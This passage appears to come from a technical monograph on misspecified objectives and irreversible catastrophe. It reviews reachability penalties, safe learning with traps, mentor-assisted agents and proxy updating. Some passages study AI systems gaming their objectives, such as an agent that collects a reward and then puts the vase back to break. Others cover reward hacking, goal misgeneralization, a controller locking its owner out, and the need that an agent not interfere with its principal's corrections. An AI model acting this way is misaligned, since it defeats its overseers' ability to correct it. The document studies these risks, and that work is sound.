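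The conclusion depends on an explicit assumption that no intervention affects the catastrophe rate. This assumption suits a sudden failure with no warning signs, but a monitor that slows the workshop machine whenever it overheats lowers the hazard. The monograph's general model covers such cases by letting the hazard depend on the system's condition.

### Thresholds from strict to graded

The strictest threshold for catastrophe based on irreversibility uses the probability of ever entering a harmful absorbing state. A modeller might call a policy catastrophic if this probability exceeds 1%. But the probability is 1 for every policy with a constant positive hazard, whether failure takes an hour or a billion years on average. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will certainly die out eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe,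 so only premature extinction can count. A usable threshold therefore has to use the probability of entering the state before a deadline.

A second approach measures how far an event lowers the best value still attainable. If V*(s) is the expected true value under the best policy from state s, the loss from moving from s to s′ is V*(s) − V*(s′). This makes the definition of a trap quantitative. In the original chain, falling into the bad state lowers the value from 91.7 to 83.3 at a discount factor of 0.99, and from 910 to 901 at 0.999. The drop never exceeds 9.1, however close the discount factor is to 1, because recovery takes ten steps on average and the system would have earned 0.909 in each of them. Falling into the permanent state lowers the value to 0 at any discount factor. A fixed percentage threshold therefore separates the two failures more clearly as the horizon grows.

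V* hardly falls when a controller locks its owner out, because it is calculated as if somebody will follow the best policy from s′ onwards.

Practical planning often calls for a third approach, which sets limits on time, cost and reliability. A state counts as irrecoverable if no policy returns the system to an acceptable state within T steps, at a cost of at most c, with probability at least p. From the bad state in the chain, the chance of recovery is 65% within 10 steps, 90% within 22 and 99% within 44. If p is 0.99, that state is irrecoverable with a deadline of 40 steps but recoverable with one of 50. The cost limit also matters, since a fire ends the workshop's business if the owner cannot afford a new machine but only delays it if the owner is insured.

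Shaik and Venkataraman use a version of this in robot simulations. They label each recoverable state with its recovery horizon, the smallest number of steps a recovery policy needs to return to the task's starting conditions. To test whether a state is recoverable, they save the simulation, try recovery routines suited to the task, and then restore the saved state. If every attempt fails, they label the state irreversible. They describe these labels as conservative, but the labels could overstate how much is irreversible, because failed attempts do not prove that recovery is impossible.

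Outside a simulator, nobody can restore an earlier state of the world and try again. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that a failure to recover by an arbitrary date does not show that a loss is permanent. An analyst who has measured only that failure should report only that. A claim of permanence also needs an explanation of why recovery will remain impossible.

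### Measures of reachability

Research on side effects, the unintended changes an agent makes while carrying out a task, had already produced graded measures of irreversibility. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y and γ is a discount factor. R is 1 if x and y are the same state and 0 if y is out of reach. With γ = 1, it is the highest achievable probability of ever getting there.

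In the original chain, the good state has a reachability of 0.908 from the bad state when γ is 0.99. This equals the bad state's value divided by the good state's value (83.3/91.7), because the bad state gives no reward and all its value comes from the prospect of leaving it. In general, reachability differs from this ratio because it does not depend on the states' values.

One possible penalty for side effects is 1 − R, where R is the reachability of some reference state, such as the starting state. With γ = 1, this penalises only irreversible changes, but it gives them all the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues show this problem in a small grid world where a box blocks the agent's way. Pushing the box into a corner traps it permanently, while pushing it sideways leaves it movable but puts the agent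 on the other side of it, unable to restore the exact starting position. Both pushes receive the full penalty, so the agent takes the shorter route and traps the box.

Their alternative, relative reachability, averages the loss of reachability over all states. Let s be the current state, s′ the reference state and |S| the number of states. The penalty is

(1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0), summed over all states x.

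Trapping the box in the corner puts more states out of reach, so it now costs more than pushing it sideways.

But the penalty is not proportional to the damage. Suppose a room contains 100 vases, each either intact or permanently broken, and the agent can break any of them. With γ = 1, each broken vase halves the number of states the agent can still reach, so the penalty for k broken vases is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. It is 0.5 for one vase and 0.75 for two, but going from ten broken vases to all 100 adds less than 0.001. The measure does respond to the size of the loss, but it gives the last ninety vases far too little weight for an owner who values every vase equally.

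Attainable utility, a measure Turner and colleagues introduced in 2019, comes closer to what the owner wants. It replaces the list of states with a list of reward functions and averages the change in the best value attainable under each. If the list contains one reward function for each intact vase, the penalty grows in proportion to the number broken. If it contains only the true objective, the penalty equals the change in V*, the second threshold above. A designer who cannot state the true objective has to use a varied list and hope that actions which ruin the prospects for what people value will also reduce the value attainable under many of the listed reward functions.

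### Permanence in definitions of existential catastrophe

According to *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for a threat that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The loss has to be both permanent and drastic, so a broken vase doesn't qualify, and neither does a terrible war followed by full recovery.

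*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) objects that requiring permanence gives odd results when escape is possible but unlikely. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the world, and humanity has a slight chance of getting free. If people do escape, the loss wasn't permanent, so the takeover doesn't count as an existential catastrophe under this definition. Yet everyone had the same reasons to prevent it as if escape had been impossible.

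Cotton-Barratt and Ord propose that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the world, leaving a 10% chance of escape. If a free future is worth 100 and a future under the regime is worth 0, the takeover lowers expected value from 100 to 10. If the chance of escape later disappears, the fall from 10 to 0 is a second existential catastrophe. If people escape instead, expected value rises back to 100, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an existential eucatastrophe. The takeover still counts as a catastrophe even if people later undo it.

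Greaves makes the fraction explicit: an event qualifies if it removes more than a share α of the difference between the expected value of humanity's future and the value if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. Greaves suggests that α could reasonably be 0.9 or 0.5. The formula has the same structure as Marklund and colleagues' definition by size, with extinction in place of orthogonal value. It no longer includes the word "permanent", but, as with that definition, a loss has to last to become large when the future is long and only a little can be lost in any single year.

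Expected value raises another difficulty because it depends on whose probabilities one uses. In a case that Greaves calls secret lock-in, a dictatorship uses AI to make its rule permanent, but only the inner circle knows. Everyone else reasonably hopes to overthrow it. If one updates expected value on the news, the day the public discovers the truth also counts as a catastrophe, because expected value collapses that day. Yet the discovery changes only what people believe about the future. Greaves prefers to ask what an event would cause, leaving aside what it would reveal. Another remedy is to use objective chances. A model with known states avoids the difficulty because V* falls when the system enters the irrecoverable state, whether or not anyone inside the model can tell.

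Sienicki and Sienicki separate how likely a disaster is from how likely people are to recover. If p is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe and Q is the probability that humanity then avoids every permanent end state, the existential risk from such catastrophes is p(1 − Q). To this they add the probability of reaching a permanent end state without such a catastrophe, for example if people gradually hand over authority until they can no longer take it back. The chain contains a path of this kind, which goes directly from the good state to the permanent one.

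A high Q, the chance of recovery after a catastrophe, is not a sufficient target for policy. Suppose the probability of a catastrophe, p, is 10% and Q is 80%, so the existential risk from catastrophes is 2%. A new safeguard prevents mostly the milder disasters, which lowers p to 4% and the existential risk to 1.5%. Q has fallen to 62.5%, even though both risks are lower.

### Permanent changes that do no harm

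Defining catastrophe by irreversibility alone would include far too many outcomes. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to break eggs to make an omelette. In another of their examples, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. An agent that tries to keep the starting state reachable will take the dish off the belt, because the customer would irreversibly change that state by eating the sushi. Good states can also be absorbing, meaning that the agent can never leave them, such as the state that gives a reward of 1 for ever in Bartlett and Tewari's example.

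One fix is to require a fall in value as well, which the measure based on V* already does. Breaking the eggs does not lower V* if the owner wants an omelette more than the eggs. The sushi case shows that the fall must also be measured against a suitable baseline. Krakovna and colleagues show that if the baseline is the world in which the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt will collect the reward and then put the vase back, so that it breaks as it would have anyway. They therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that one step, and follow the effects of both choices forward.

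A permanent fall in value can be too small to count as a catastrophe, as with the robot's broken vase. Suppose the vase adds 0.001 a day to its owner's life, which is otherwise worth 1 a day. Once it is broken, the total loss grows for ever, reaching 1 after 1,000 days and 10 after 10,000. This makes breaking the vase a trap by Kosoy's test, but the loss is always about 0.1% of the total value of the owner's life. A definition based on permanence therefore also needs a minimum size of loss. That minimum should be a fraction of the value at stake, because almost any permanent loss eventually becomes large in absolute terms.

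### Disasters that people recover from

The opposite objection is that the criterion excludes real catastrophes. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* recounts how the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Parfit held that the difference between the two wars is greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because the surviving 1% might rebuild civilisation. But a war that killed almost eight billion people would clearly be a catastrophe even if the survivors did rebuild.

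Parfit's ranking depends on the time horizon in the same way as the chain does. Suppose the survivors of the smaller war need 1,000 years to rebuild, and count those years as worth nothing. Over a million-year future, the smaller war destroys 0.1% of the total value and the larger one destroys all of it. Over only 1,000 years, the two wars are equally bad.

One reply is to use two terms, keeping "existential catastrophe" for permanent losses and "global catastrophe" for the wider class. This settles the vocabulary, but anyone who adopts it also accepts that a catastrophe in the ordinary sense need not be irreversible.

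A different reply is that the smaller war is irreversible after all, since the dead do not come back. Whether a model includes a recovery depends on which states the modeller treats as the same. The world returns to its earlier state if that state is the level of technology and population, but not if it is a list of the people who are alive. This reply preserves the definition but makes it much less informative, because every event is irreversible when described in enough detail. Recovery also restores only the flow of value from then on, so the 9 points lost to a bad spell in the chain are never regained.

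### States that are almost absorbing

Few real states are strictly absorbing, meaning impossible to leave. Foresters can replant a cleared forest, dictatorships can fall, and owners can rebuild a burned factory. A definition of catastrophe limited to absorbing states might cover little besides extinction.

In the chain, it makes little difference whether the third state is impossible to leave or only very hard to leave. Suppose it has an exit that opens with probability one in a million per step. The environment is now communicating and contains no trap. The long-run average rises from 0 to 0.001, and the value at a discount factor of 0.999 is still 477. If the exit opens with probability one in a thousand, the average is 0.476 and the discounted value is 626. Neither quantity jumps as the exit probability approaches zero. A state behaves like an absorbing one whenever escape takes much longer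 than the horizon. The τ + D bound reflects this, because a diameter of a million steps allows a loss of a million.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) treats irreversibility as a matter of degree, with an absorbing state as the extreme case. It adds that an agent may be unable to leave a state even though an outsider could restore the system. For example, a robot with a flat battery cannot recharge itself, but its owner can plug it in.

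Under the graded view, a modeller has to choose a time horizon, an acceptable cost and a required probability of recovery, and whether a loss counts as catastrophic may depend on each choice. The strict definition involves the same choices, because calling a state absorbing means judging that its exits are too slow, too costly or too unlikely to include in the model.

### The value of keeping options open

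Economists have studied irreversible choices since 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, analysed decisions such as whether to develop a natural area. Both papers showed that even for someone who is not averse to risk, an irreversible choice that looks best on average can be a mistake, because it prevents them from acting on later information. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning led to the term "quasi-option value" for the value of remaining able to respond to new information.

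Suppose a dam is worth 10 but would destroy a valley. The valley is equally likely to be worth 0 or 18 if it is kept, so it is worth 9 on average. A planner who compares the averages builds the dam. But next year a survey will show which value is correct. A planner who waits can keep the valley if it is worth 18 and build the dam if it is worth 0, which gives an average of 14. Building now therefore gives up 4 on average, which is the value of keeping the option open.

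This value depends on how irreversible the dam is, which is a matter of degree. If removing the dam and restoring the valley costs c, a planner who has already built will find it worthwhile to do so when the valley turns out to be worth 18, as long as c is below 8. Waiting is then better than building at once by only c/2. The advantage is 0 if restoration is free, 2 if it costs 4, and 4 if it costs 8 or more.

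V* already includes this value if the model includes the survey, because the best policy uses whatever it will learn. Building the dam lowers V* from 14 to 10. A comparison between fixed plans, which ignores the survey, would instead show that building the dam gains 1 over keeping the valley. Attainable utility rests on a similar idea. An agent that stays able to do well under many reward functions also preserves options for a principal who does not yet know, or cannot yet state, which is the true one.

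An agent with a flawed proxy has no such reason to wait. If its objective is the amount of electricity sold, it builds the dam at once, because nothing the survey could find would change its score. The proxy leaves out the value of the valley, so it also leaves out the value of finding out what the valley is worth.

Option value does not always favour caution. If a year without the dam costs more than 4 in lost electricity, the planner should build now. Delay can be irreversible too, for example if a rare fish will die out unless someone builds a reservoir this year. Waiting helps only if the information can arrive without anyone taking the irreversible action. The survey can show the valley's value without flooding it, but an agent in an unfamiliar environment may be able to discover that an action is fatal only by trying it.

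## Learning when some mistakes are permanent

The loss from the permanent state in the chain example was easy to calculate because every probability was given. An agent that has to learn the probabilities by acting faces a harder problem.

### Two doors

Suppose an agent has to go through one of two doors that look alike. One leads to a room where it receives a reward of 1 per step forever, and the other to a room where it receives 0 per step forever. Neither room has an exit. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Kosoy used an almost identical example in 2019.

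The good room may be on the left or on the right. Let p be the probability that the agent goes left. Over T steps, its expected regret is (1 − p)T if the good room is on the left and pT if it is on the right. These add up to T, so any algorithm has expected regret of at least T/2 in one of the two worlds. Waiting outside does not help, because the agent earns nothing there and learns nothing about the rooms.

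If the rooms had exits, the agent could try one room, leave if the reward was 0, and lose only a couple of steps. Prior knowledge also helps, but only as far as it is reliable. An agent that is rightly 99% sure of the left door has an expected regret of 0.01T, which is much smaller than T/2 but still grows in proportion to T.

The agent in this example has the true objective, so none of its regret is Goodhart loss. Traps and ignorance can cause a catastrophe without any proxy. If an agent ends badly in a model with unknown traps, the modeller can therefore attribute the outcome to the proxy only by showing that an agent with the true objective and the same knowledge would have done better.

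### How standard guarantees avoid the problem

The usual goal in learning theory is sublinear regret, meaning total regret grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per step goes to 0. This is impossible in the two-door example, which is why most guarantees assume resets or a communicating environment, or take earlier mistakes as given.

With resets, an agent loses little from a wrong choice. If it plays 1,000 episodes of 100 steps and starts outside the doors each time, choosing the wrong door in the first episode means it loses the reward from 100 of its 100,000 steps, and it can choose correctly from then on.

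*Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) studies a form of regret that takes earlier mistakes as given and compares the agent with the best policy from the states the agent itself reaches. This makes sublinear regret possible without assuming the agent can return to earlier states. But an agent in the bad room then has no further regret, because nothing it could do there would earn more.

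Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that asymptotic optimality, a standard for agents in very general environments, is also easy for an agent in a trap to meet. The standard requires only that the value of the agent's policy approach the best value attainable from its current position.

Algorithms built for such guarantees can be dangerous when the theorems' assumptions don't hold. According to Kosoy, algorithms that achieve sublinear episodic regret in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring. Cohen and colleagues prove a related result for an agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. If no course of action in its actual environment can keep rewards close to the maximum forever, then with probability 1 any given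 event either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to cause.

To be sure of finding the best policy in every environment, an agent has to keep trying everything. If it keeps having opportunities to destroy itself, each with at least some fixed chance of success, it will eventually do so unless it loses the ability. Cohen and colleagues call this loss incapacitation.

### Asking a mentor

The agent at the doors needs information it can get without going through them. In 2024, Plaut and colleagues studied an agent that can ask a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises a medical system. At each step the agent observes an input and either acts on its own or asks. If it asks, the mentor shows which action they would take, and the agent takes it.

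The payoff of an action is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore the product of its payoffs, and its regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own. The agent never observes payoffs, because people can see whether a catastrophe has happened but not how likely it was.

As the horizon T grows, the share of steps on which the agent asks must approach 0, and so must its total regret, not just its average regret. To see why the average isn't enough, suppose an agent makes √T mistakes in T steps, and each mistake has a 10% chance of causing irreparable harm. Over 10,000 steps it makes 100 mistakes, a rate of 1%, and has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe. Over a million steps the mistake rate falls to 0.1%, but the agent makes 1,000 mistakes and is practically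 certain to cause a catastrophe.

The number of mistakes times the risk of each has to shrink. Since the number may grow with T, the risk per mistake has to fall faster than the number grows. Plaut and colleagues make this possible by assuming that knowledge transfers between similar inputs, which they call local generalisation. If the agent faces input x but takes the action the mentor would take in x′, its payoff differs from that of the mentor's action in x by at most L times the distance between x and x′. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly right for a 3.1 mm spot.

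### Why a mentor is not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with this assumption, any algorithm whose number of questions grows more slowly than T has a worst-case regret approaching 1. This means that in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor is perfectly safe.

An example with L = 1 and two possible actions shows how this happens. Suppose inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, the horizon is 100 million steps, and the agent may ask 10,000 questions.

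1. Divide the inputs into a million equal sections, and let a coin toss decide which action is right in each section. An answer about one section is no use in another.
2. The agent can ask about at most 10,000 sections, so in at least 99% of them it has to guess, and it guesses wrong about half the time.
3. Local generalisation limits the harm of a wrong action to 1 in 2 million at the middle of a section and nothing at its edges, or 1 in 4 million on average.
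4. The agent makes about 50 million mistakes. Together they leave it with a chance of about 4 in a million of avoiding catastrophe.

The number of sections has to be well above the number of questions and well below the number of steps. With 100 million sections, each mistake would do so little harm that the agent would have at least a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

The mentor in this example has a million unrelated rules, and would have even more with a longer horizon. Learning becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy giving every possible combination of answers. For example, policies of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than some cut-off" have a VC dimension of 1, because with two obstacles at different distances, no cut-off makes a car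 brake for the farther one and not for the nearer one. The theorem also requires that inputs not be too concentrated in a few places. If an adversary chooses the inputs freely, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.

### The algorithm and its bounds

The algorithm has two parts. The first, a standard learner called Hedge, keeps the number of mistakes small. It gives each candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor at random moments, and reduces the weights of policies that predicted a different answer. The second part keeps the risk of each mistake small by checking for unfamiliar inputs. Before acting, the agent finds the nearest earlier input for which the mentor chose the proposed action. If that input is too far from the current one, it asks the mentor.

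For inputs with n dimensions, the bound on regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the bound on questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The table shows the case n = 1, without constants or logarithms.

| Horizon T | Mistakes | Greatest risk of each | Total added risk | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.1% | 3% |
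| 1 trillion | 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 1% |

An agent with a longer horizon faces less total risk, even though risk accumulates within a single run. It uses a stricter test of familiarity from the start, so each of its mistakes is much less dangerous.

The bound measures only the risk that the agent adds to the mentor's. If the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance approaches 5%, and if the mentor is sure to cause one eventually, vanishing regret gives no assurance that the agent will avoid one. The bound also depends heavily on local generalisation. Without it, any departure from the mentor's choice could be fatal, and Plaut and colleagues show that an agent cannot reliably avoid every mistake even when the other conditions hold.

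### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, and its agent aims only to avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward in an MDP with traps and no resets, while needing the mentor less and less. The 2025 paper proves that it can. It defines regret as the mentor's total reward in the states the mentor would have reached, minus the agent's total reward in the states the agent reached. An agent that chooses the wrong door therefore has a regret of about T.

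The proof converts an ordinary learner into a safe one in three steps.

1. Begin with an algorithm that predicts the mentor's action and sees the right answer every time. Let it see the answer only on k randomly chosen steps, on average. Its bound for k steps then grows by a factor of T/k.
2. Add the check for unfamiliar states. Each remaining mistake now carries little risk, so the total chance of catastrophe goes to 0.
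3. Run the same algorithm in the MDP without changing it. If its bound on total catastrophe risk is R, its regret in the MDP is at most (T + 1)R.

The last step works because the agent never observes payoffs. Its behaviour cannot depend on them, so the guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose payoff functions that represent the probabilities of moving into particular groups of states. Avoiding catastrophe under all of them keeps the states the agent visits close to those the mentor would have visited.

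To turn this into a statement about reward, they split the regret into two parts by imagining a mentor who acts in the agent's states. State-based regret is what the mentor would earn in the mentor's own states minus what the mentor would earn in the agent's. Action-based regret is what the mentor would earn in the agent's states minus what the agent earns there. The first is at most TR and the second at most R.

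The two-door example shows why the split is useful. Suppose the mentor would have gone left, to the good room, but the agent goes right, to the bad one. Every action in the bad room earns 0, so the agent's action-based regret stops growing once it is inside, while its state-based regret grows by 1 at every step. Measures that compare an agent only with what was possible in the states it visited leave out state-based regret, and therefore the loss from being trapped.

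The factor of T is also why the total risk has to vanish, not just the average risk per step. An agent that falls into a trap early can lose the whole T, so a 1% risk of this means an expected loss of up to 0.01T. If R goes to 0, the expected loss grows more slowly than T.

The resulting theorem shows that total regret and the number of questions each grow no faster than roughly T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so both go to 0 per step. It allows infinitely many states and assumes, as before, a known and learnable class of mentor policies, local generalisation, and either states that are not too concentrated or the stricter limit on the class. Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent for regret in 2012 for infinite-state environments where every error is recoverable, so by this measure a mentor makes up for the presence of traps.

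But the guarantee is slow to take effect. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the share of steps on which the algorithm asks a question falls to 1% after 100 million steps if states have one dimension, 10^16 steps if they have three, and 10^44 steps if they have ten. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It also needs exact distances between states. This amounts to needing a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which does not exist.

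### Delegating to a merely sane advisor

An agent that learns only by imitation can at best match its mentor. Kosoy had earlier proved a stronger result for a simpler class of environments. In Kosoy's setting, delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can act itself or let an advisor choose the action. The advisor must be "sane", meaning they never enter a trap and in every state have at least a small probability of taking the best long-term action. They may act poorly most of the time. In an environment with no traps, even an advisor who acts at random is sane, so an agent that always delegated could still have high regret.

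The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. From time to time it picks one at random, weighted by current probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. It takes an action only if, under every hypothesis still on the list, the advisor might take the same action in that state. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. In the example with two doors, the agent delegates once, sees which door the advisor takes, and learns where the good room is.

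Let H be the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). Regret grows at most as H^(3/4), and the number of delegations roughly as H^(1/4). If we ignore constants, an agent with a horizon of 100 million steps loses about 1% of the value and delegates about 100 times. But the constants can be large, because with N hypotheses both bounds contain a factor of N^1.5, which is 1,000 when N is 100. The bounds also require that one of the N hypotheses is true and that the environment has finitely many states.

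*New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes two extensions. In one, under certain assumptions, the channels through which the agent receives its reward and advice never become corrupted. In the other, the agent can avert catastrophes that the advisor could not avert alone.

### Pessimism

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows environments that have infinitely many states or are not MDPs. Its agent assigns probabilities to a possibly infinite list of world-models. It selects the most probable models until their total probability reaches β, then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across them. It asks a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every policy has a worst-case value of zero. The agent would ask when facing the two doors, because each choice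 yields zero reward in some plausible model.

Their main safety result covers events that have never happened before, including ones the designers did not think of. The argument runs as follows.

1. Choose any event E that has never happened and that a computer could detect within certain limits on time and memory.
2. The agent's list then includes a model that matches the real world exactly until E happens, after which every reward is zero.
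3. Until E happens, no observation can count against this model any more than against the truth.
4. If β is high enough, the agent goes on counting this model among the plausible ones. The worst case of any action that causes E is then zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor.

The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time without the mentor is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the prior probability of the model in which E ends all reward. If w is 0.001, a bound of 1% requires β to be 0.99999. An event that takes a long program to describe would typically have a much smaller w and so need an even higher β.

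A pessimistic agent can still improve on its mentor. In one example, a mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. In general, the agent's value eventually reaches at least the mentor's, and the probability of asking the mentor goes to 0.

But these results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to get there. Cohen and Hutter note that traps make regret bounds impossible in environments this general. The calculations are also intractable except for very simple lists of models. The safety theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so a very pessimistic agent will also leave it to the mentor to do anything beneficial for the first time.

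### Learning without a mentor

Giving every deployed system a mentor may be too expensive or too slow. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. At each step the agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy, for a reward that is at most 1 but may be arbitrarily negative. The policy works well on the most familiar input, and its reward can change by at most L per unit of distance from that input.

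If abstaining is always safe, the agent can explore near the familiar input and abstain elsewhere. The algorithm sets a trusted region of radius ln T, where T is the number of steps, and divides it into small cells. It follows the policy in each cell until evidence shows that the policy does harm there. For a million steps, the radius is about 14, so if L is 1, any single trial loses at most about 14, which is tiny compared with a million. Liaw and Plaut prove that regret is sublinear when inputs are drawn independently from any fixed distribution.

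Caution fails when every input is unfamiliar. Suppose all inputs lie at a distance of T, and the policy's reward at each step might be either 1 or 1 − LT. An agent that always abstains loses T in the first case, and an agent that tries the policy once loses LT − 1 in the second. As in the two-door problem, every algorithm has regret proportional to T in at least one of the two cases.

The model contains no traps. A loss of T in a single step ruins a run of T steps, but a long enough run would make up for it. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge this and suggest studying trap states in future work. In their model a loss is irreparable because it is very large, much as a low enough floor produced an enormous loss in the model of omitted features.

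### Traps and a wrong proxy together

None of these agents optimises a wrong proxy. Kosoy's agent, like Cohen and Hutter's, observes the reward it is supposed to maximise, and Plaut and colleagues' agents that ask a mentor learn only from the mentor's choices. There appears to be no published theorem about the regret of an agent that optimises a flawed objective while facing unknown traps.

Kosoy came close in an earlier post, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which the agent knows neither the environment nor the reward function and the advisor knows both. The agent is uncertain about the true objective but does not pursue a wrong one. The result also relies on a strong assumption, that the advisor is more likely to choose the best action than any other action. A follow-up, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, relaxes this assumption but lets the agent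 observe the true reward.

By contrast, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* addresses flawed proxies but not permanent mistakes. It starts with a flawed proxy and learns a correction from people's preferences between pairs of runs, typically one by the policy that optimises the current proxy and one by a trusted reference policy. A variant of the method has sublinear regret. But each run lasts a fixed number of steps and the next starts afresh, so no mistake carries over. The method also finds a flaw by letting the agent exploit it. If the workshop controller burned down the machine, people would prefer the other run and the proxy would improve, but the next run could happen only if the machine were simulated.

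Part of Cohen and Hutter's result still applies when the proxy is wrong, because the proof that the agent avoids unprecedented events does not depend on whether the reward it observes is what people want. A sufficiently pessimistic workshop controller that maximised the count of all parts would therefore probably not cause the first fire. However, the result about performance would only guarantee that its count eventually matched the mentor's. The controller could still produce mostly scrap, provided that doing so involved nothing unprecedented, but this Goodhart loss would be recoverable.

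The closest experiment suggests that a wrong proxy can also interfere with asking for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right and often jumped over the coin. They then let the agent ask for help from a second agent trained on the new levels. They compared different rules for when to ask, testing each rule on 1,000 levels.

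Help improved the results under every rule for when to ask. But an agent that asked when it was unsure what to do usually asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better. It also did about as well as asking when a detector flagged an unusual observation, probably because it brought help earlier in the level.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two further systems on the new levels to decide when to ask. The one given the screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The one given only the agent's internal representation of the screen asked 6.1% of the time with the coin visible and 13.4% without it. The representation seemed to contain no information about the coin, which the agent had never needed to detect in training.

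Each level of CoinRun starts afresh, so these mistakes were harmless. In an environment with traps, the same weakness would undermine the check for unfamiliar states. That check works only if the agent's measure of distance reflects whatever makes a situation dangerous, and an agent trained on a proxy may treat two situations as the same because they differ only in something the proxy leaves out.

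## When the principal can correct the objective, and when that power is lost

The theorems on omitted features and on fixed objectives assume that the principal chooses a proxy once and never revises it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that regular updates by the principal can make the same incomplete proxies useful, provided that the agent does not change the world too fast and never interferes with the updates.

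### Updating the proxy

In the extended model, the principal reviews the world at fixed intervals. At each review, the principal sees everything that has happened and can keep the proxy, replace it, or switch the agent off. Switching the agent off freezes the world in its current state.

Reviews alone do not guarantee that the principal can limit the loss. An agent could raise an included feature at a tiny rate ε while lowering an omitted one at the rate 1/ε. The proxy score would rise, and any amount of true value could be lost before the first review. The principal's best response to such an agent is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which lowers an omitted feature only to free resources for an included one and wastes no resources.

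The principal also has to put the right features into the proxy. A feature's sensitivity is the true utility gained per unit of budget spent on it. If the proxy contains the most sensitive features and values them as the principal does, and returns are diminishing, then there is a region around the current state where an efficient agent that increases the proxy also increases true utility. If the agent is slow enough, or reviews are frequent enough, that it stays in that region between reviews, every round leaves the principal better off.

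Neth's example with happiness x and beauty y illustrates the condition. The budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and true utility is x + y. Suppose the world starts at x = 2 and y = 4, where true utility is 6. Happiness is four times as sensitive as beauty there, so the principal makes x the proxy. An efficient agent raises x by lowering y, and true utility stays above 6 until x reaches 4. If x rises by one unit an hour, the first review has to come within two hours. If the agent works ten times as fast, the review has to come within 12 minutes.

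The safe interval also shrinks as true utility rises. After one hour, x = 3, y ≈ 3.58 and true utility is 6.58. The agent can then raise x by only 0.58 before true utility falls below this new level, so another full hour would undo all the progress. At x = y ≈ 3.32, the two features are equally sensitive and the safe distance is zero. That point is the optimum here, but with more features the method can get stuck before the optimum, because it stops working once the most sensitive omitted feature is as sensitive as the least sensitive included one.

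Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy requires the agent to keep every feature outside the proxy exactly at its starting level. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility, and no reviews are needed. The agent can use only what is left of the budget, so it raises x to 3.58 from (3, 3) and can do nothing from (2, 4), where the budget is fully used. If the principal also keeps updating the proxy, always including the most and least sensitive features, the world converges to the optimum. But the agent has to recognise and protect every feature people care about, including those they left out of the proxy, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult.

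Updating the proxy also demands a lot of the principal. In the content example, the designers would have to add community well-being to the proxy once well-being became the most sensitive feature, even though they can hardly measure it.

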